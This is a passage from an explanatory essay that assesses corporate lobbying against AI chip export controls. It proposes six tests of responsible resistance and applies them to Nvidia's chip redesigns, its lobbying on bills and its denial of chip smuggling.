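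Noerr-Pennington also began as a defence against antitrust suits, and companies facing other claims can't always rely on the right of petition. Tobacco companies argued that their rights to speak and petition shielded them from the government's fraud case. The appeals court disagreed because those rights do not cover deliberately false or misleading statements, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. Oil companies are now making similar arguments in the climate lawsuits, and Horner concludes that the law may not protect some of their statements.

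A company can have a right to lobby and still use it wrongly. The court protected lobbying by interested companies partly because officials need the information those companies have. A company that uses this protection to give officials false information defeats one of the main reasons for it.

### Adding blame or revealing it

Resistance can also show what a company cares about. If a company opposes every safeguard, people may fairly suspect that it has accepted the danger for the sake of sales, though it may sincerely think that each rule would fail. Silence doesn't prove that a company cares about the danger, either. A small chipmaker may stay quiet only because it expects Nvidia to lobby for it.

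This kind of evidence reveals blame without adding to it, as a thief's diary helps to convict him but does not make the theft worse. If a company fights a rule that would only require it to check its customers, we have reason to doubt that it checks them now. That doubt may raise our estimate of its blame for past sales, but it would be a mistake to count the same indifference again as a new offence.

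Deceit, by contrast, does add blame. Suppose the directors of two chipmakers care equally little about where their chips go. One company says nothing, and the other falsely assures Congress that nobody smuggles its chips. The directors' characters are equally bad, but the company that lied has also misled lawmakers and perhaps deprived other people of a safeguard. It is more to blame than the silent company even if Congress passes the bill anyway. If it had instead truthfully warned Congress about a security flaw in the tracking software, it would be no more to blame than the silent company, and probably less.

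### Standards for responsible lobbying

Some writers have tried to turn such judgments into standards that companies can follow. *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), by the consultancy Carnstone, has five principles: legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity. Carnstone holds that good and bad lobbying differ mainly in how companies lobby, not in what they lobby for, so people who disagree about China can apply the same standard. But how a company lobbies can't be the only test, since an open and truthful campaign could still defeat a rule that would have saved thousands of lives. Carnstone partly allows for this by asking companies to make a public-interest case for what they want.

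*Lobbying and the responsible firm*, a review of academic work, discusses the legal scholar Daniel Ostas's question of whether a lobbyist should promote his client's interests, as an advocate does, or the common good, as a citizen should. Advocates in court can fairly be one-sided because the other side also has a lawyer and a judge hears both. Chipmakers have well-informed opponents, such as Anthropic, so they can fairly act as advocates at a public hearing. At a private dinner with senators, nobody is there to correct them, so they ought to give a more balanced account.

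The review also doubts that transparency would solve the problem. Spending is easier to disclose than what a lobbyist says, and companies can disclose information in ways that keep people from noticing it. Nvidia's lobbying reports show how much it spent, but not what Tim Teter said when he called officials. A better test is whether opponents could see the company's argument and answer it.

These points, together with the objections to obstruction and the replies to them, suggest six tests of a company's resistance:

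- Truthful: did it say only what it had good reason to believe, and correct its mistakes?
- Open: could opponents see its argument and answer it?
- Aimed at a flaw: would it have dropped its objection if officials had fixed the fault?
- Alternative: did it propose another way to reduce the danger?
- Compliance: did it follow the existing rules, in substance as well as in form?
- Proportionate: was its case strong enough, given what could happen if it was wrong?

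Proportionality needs the most judgment. In principle, a rule is worth having if:

reduction in the yearly chance of harm × size of the harm > yearly cost of the rule

The servers that location checks need would cost $12.5 million a year by the upper estimate. The checks would be worth that much if they reduced the yearly chance of a disaster causing $1 trillion of damage by 1 in 80,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of new security flaws and lost customers, which could be far larger. A company that fights the checks because of those costs should therefore have good evidence of them.

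### The chip cases

The table applies the tests to Nvidia, on what the public knows in early December 2026.

| Case | Truthful | Open | Aimed at a flaw | Alternative | Compliance | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 redesign | yes | yes | no | no | in form only | no |
| H20 redesign | yes | yes | no | no | mostly | partly |
| AI Diffusion Rule | partly | yes | partly | no | not yet due | yes |
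| GAIN AI Act | mostly | partly | partly | no | never law | yes |
| Chip Security Act | partly | partly | partly | yes, but late | not yet law | no |
| Denial of smuggling | no | yes | no | no | unclear | no |
| H200 licence conditions | unclear | no | unclear | unclear | unclear | no |

The campaign against the Diffusion Rule does best on these tests, because anyone could check Nvidia's exaggerations and many of the flaws it pointed to in the rule were real. Nvidia falls short mainly because it named no part of the rule that it would keep. Microsoft did, and it would pass nearly every test.

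The fight over the GAIN AI Act was less open, because congressional leaders dropped the bill in private. But a mistake about which customers should get scarce chips first was unlikely to kill anyone, so Nvidia could justifiably oppose the Act on weaker evidence than it would need to oppose a safety rule.

The two redesigns differ on compliance, because the H20 gave up most of the H100's computing power for AI and the H800 gave up none. The tests suit redesigns less well than lobbying, because a company that designs around a rule is using the rule's flaws and has no interest in getting officials to fix them. Nvidia could have told officials that the H20's fast memory made it very good at running models. Few companies would volunteer that after what happened to AMD's chip in 2024, so the "no" under "alternative" should count for less for a redesign than for a campaign against a safeguard.

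Nvidia's record on the Chip Security Act is harder to judge because it changed. At first the company argued mainly against kill switches, which the bill did not require. Its own tracking software is a real but partial alternative to the bill. Nvidia does badly on proportionality because the bill would mostly gather evidence that neither the company nor its critics now have about how many chips smugglers are moving.

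Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of chip diversion is the clearest case of added blame. He made it openly, but that helped less than it did with the Diffusion Rule, because outsiders could not check Nvidia's sales and inspection records. The claim also cast doubt on the need for any rule against smuggling, so officials could not have answered it by improving a bill. Even if he was only careless, he misled people about a danger that few companies knew more about than Nvidia.

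Nvidia's conduct over the H200 conditions could be better or worse than that, depending on whether Teter only passed on what the buyers would accept or pressed for edits that he knew would make diversion easier. The House committee could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the edits. Either way, Nvidia does badly on proportionality, because Huang lobbied for the sales while, by his own account, knowing little about the military uses of his company's technology.

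Too little is public about the lobbying against this year's chip bills to judge it on most of the tests. It does poorly on openness because Huang chose a private dinner with senators over a public hearing.
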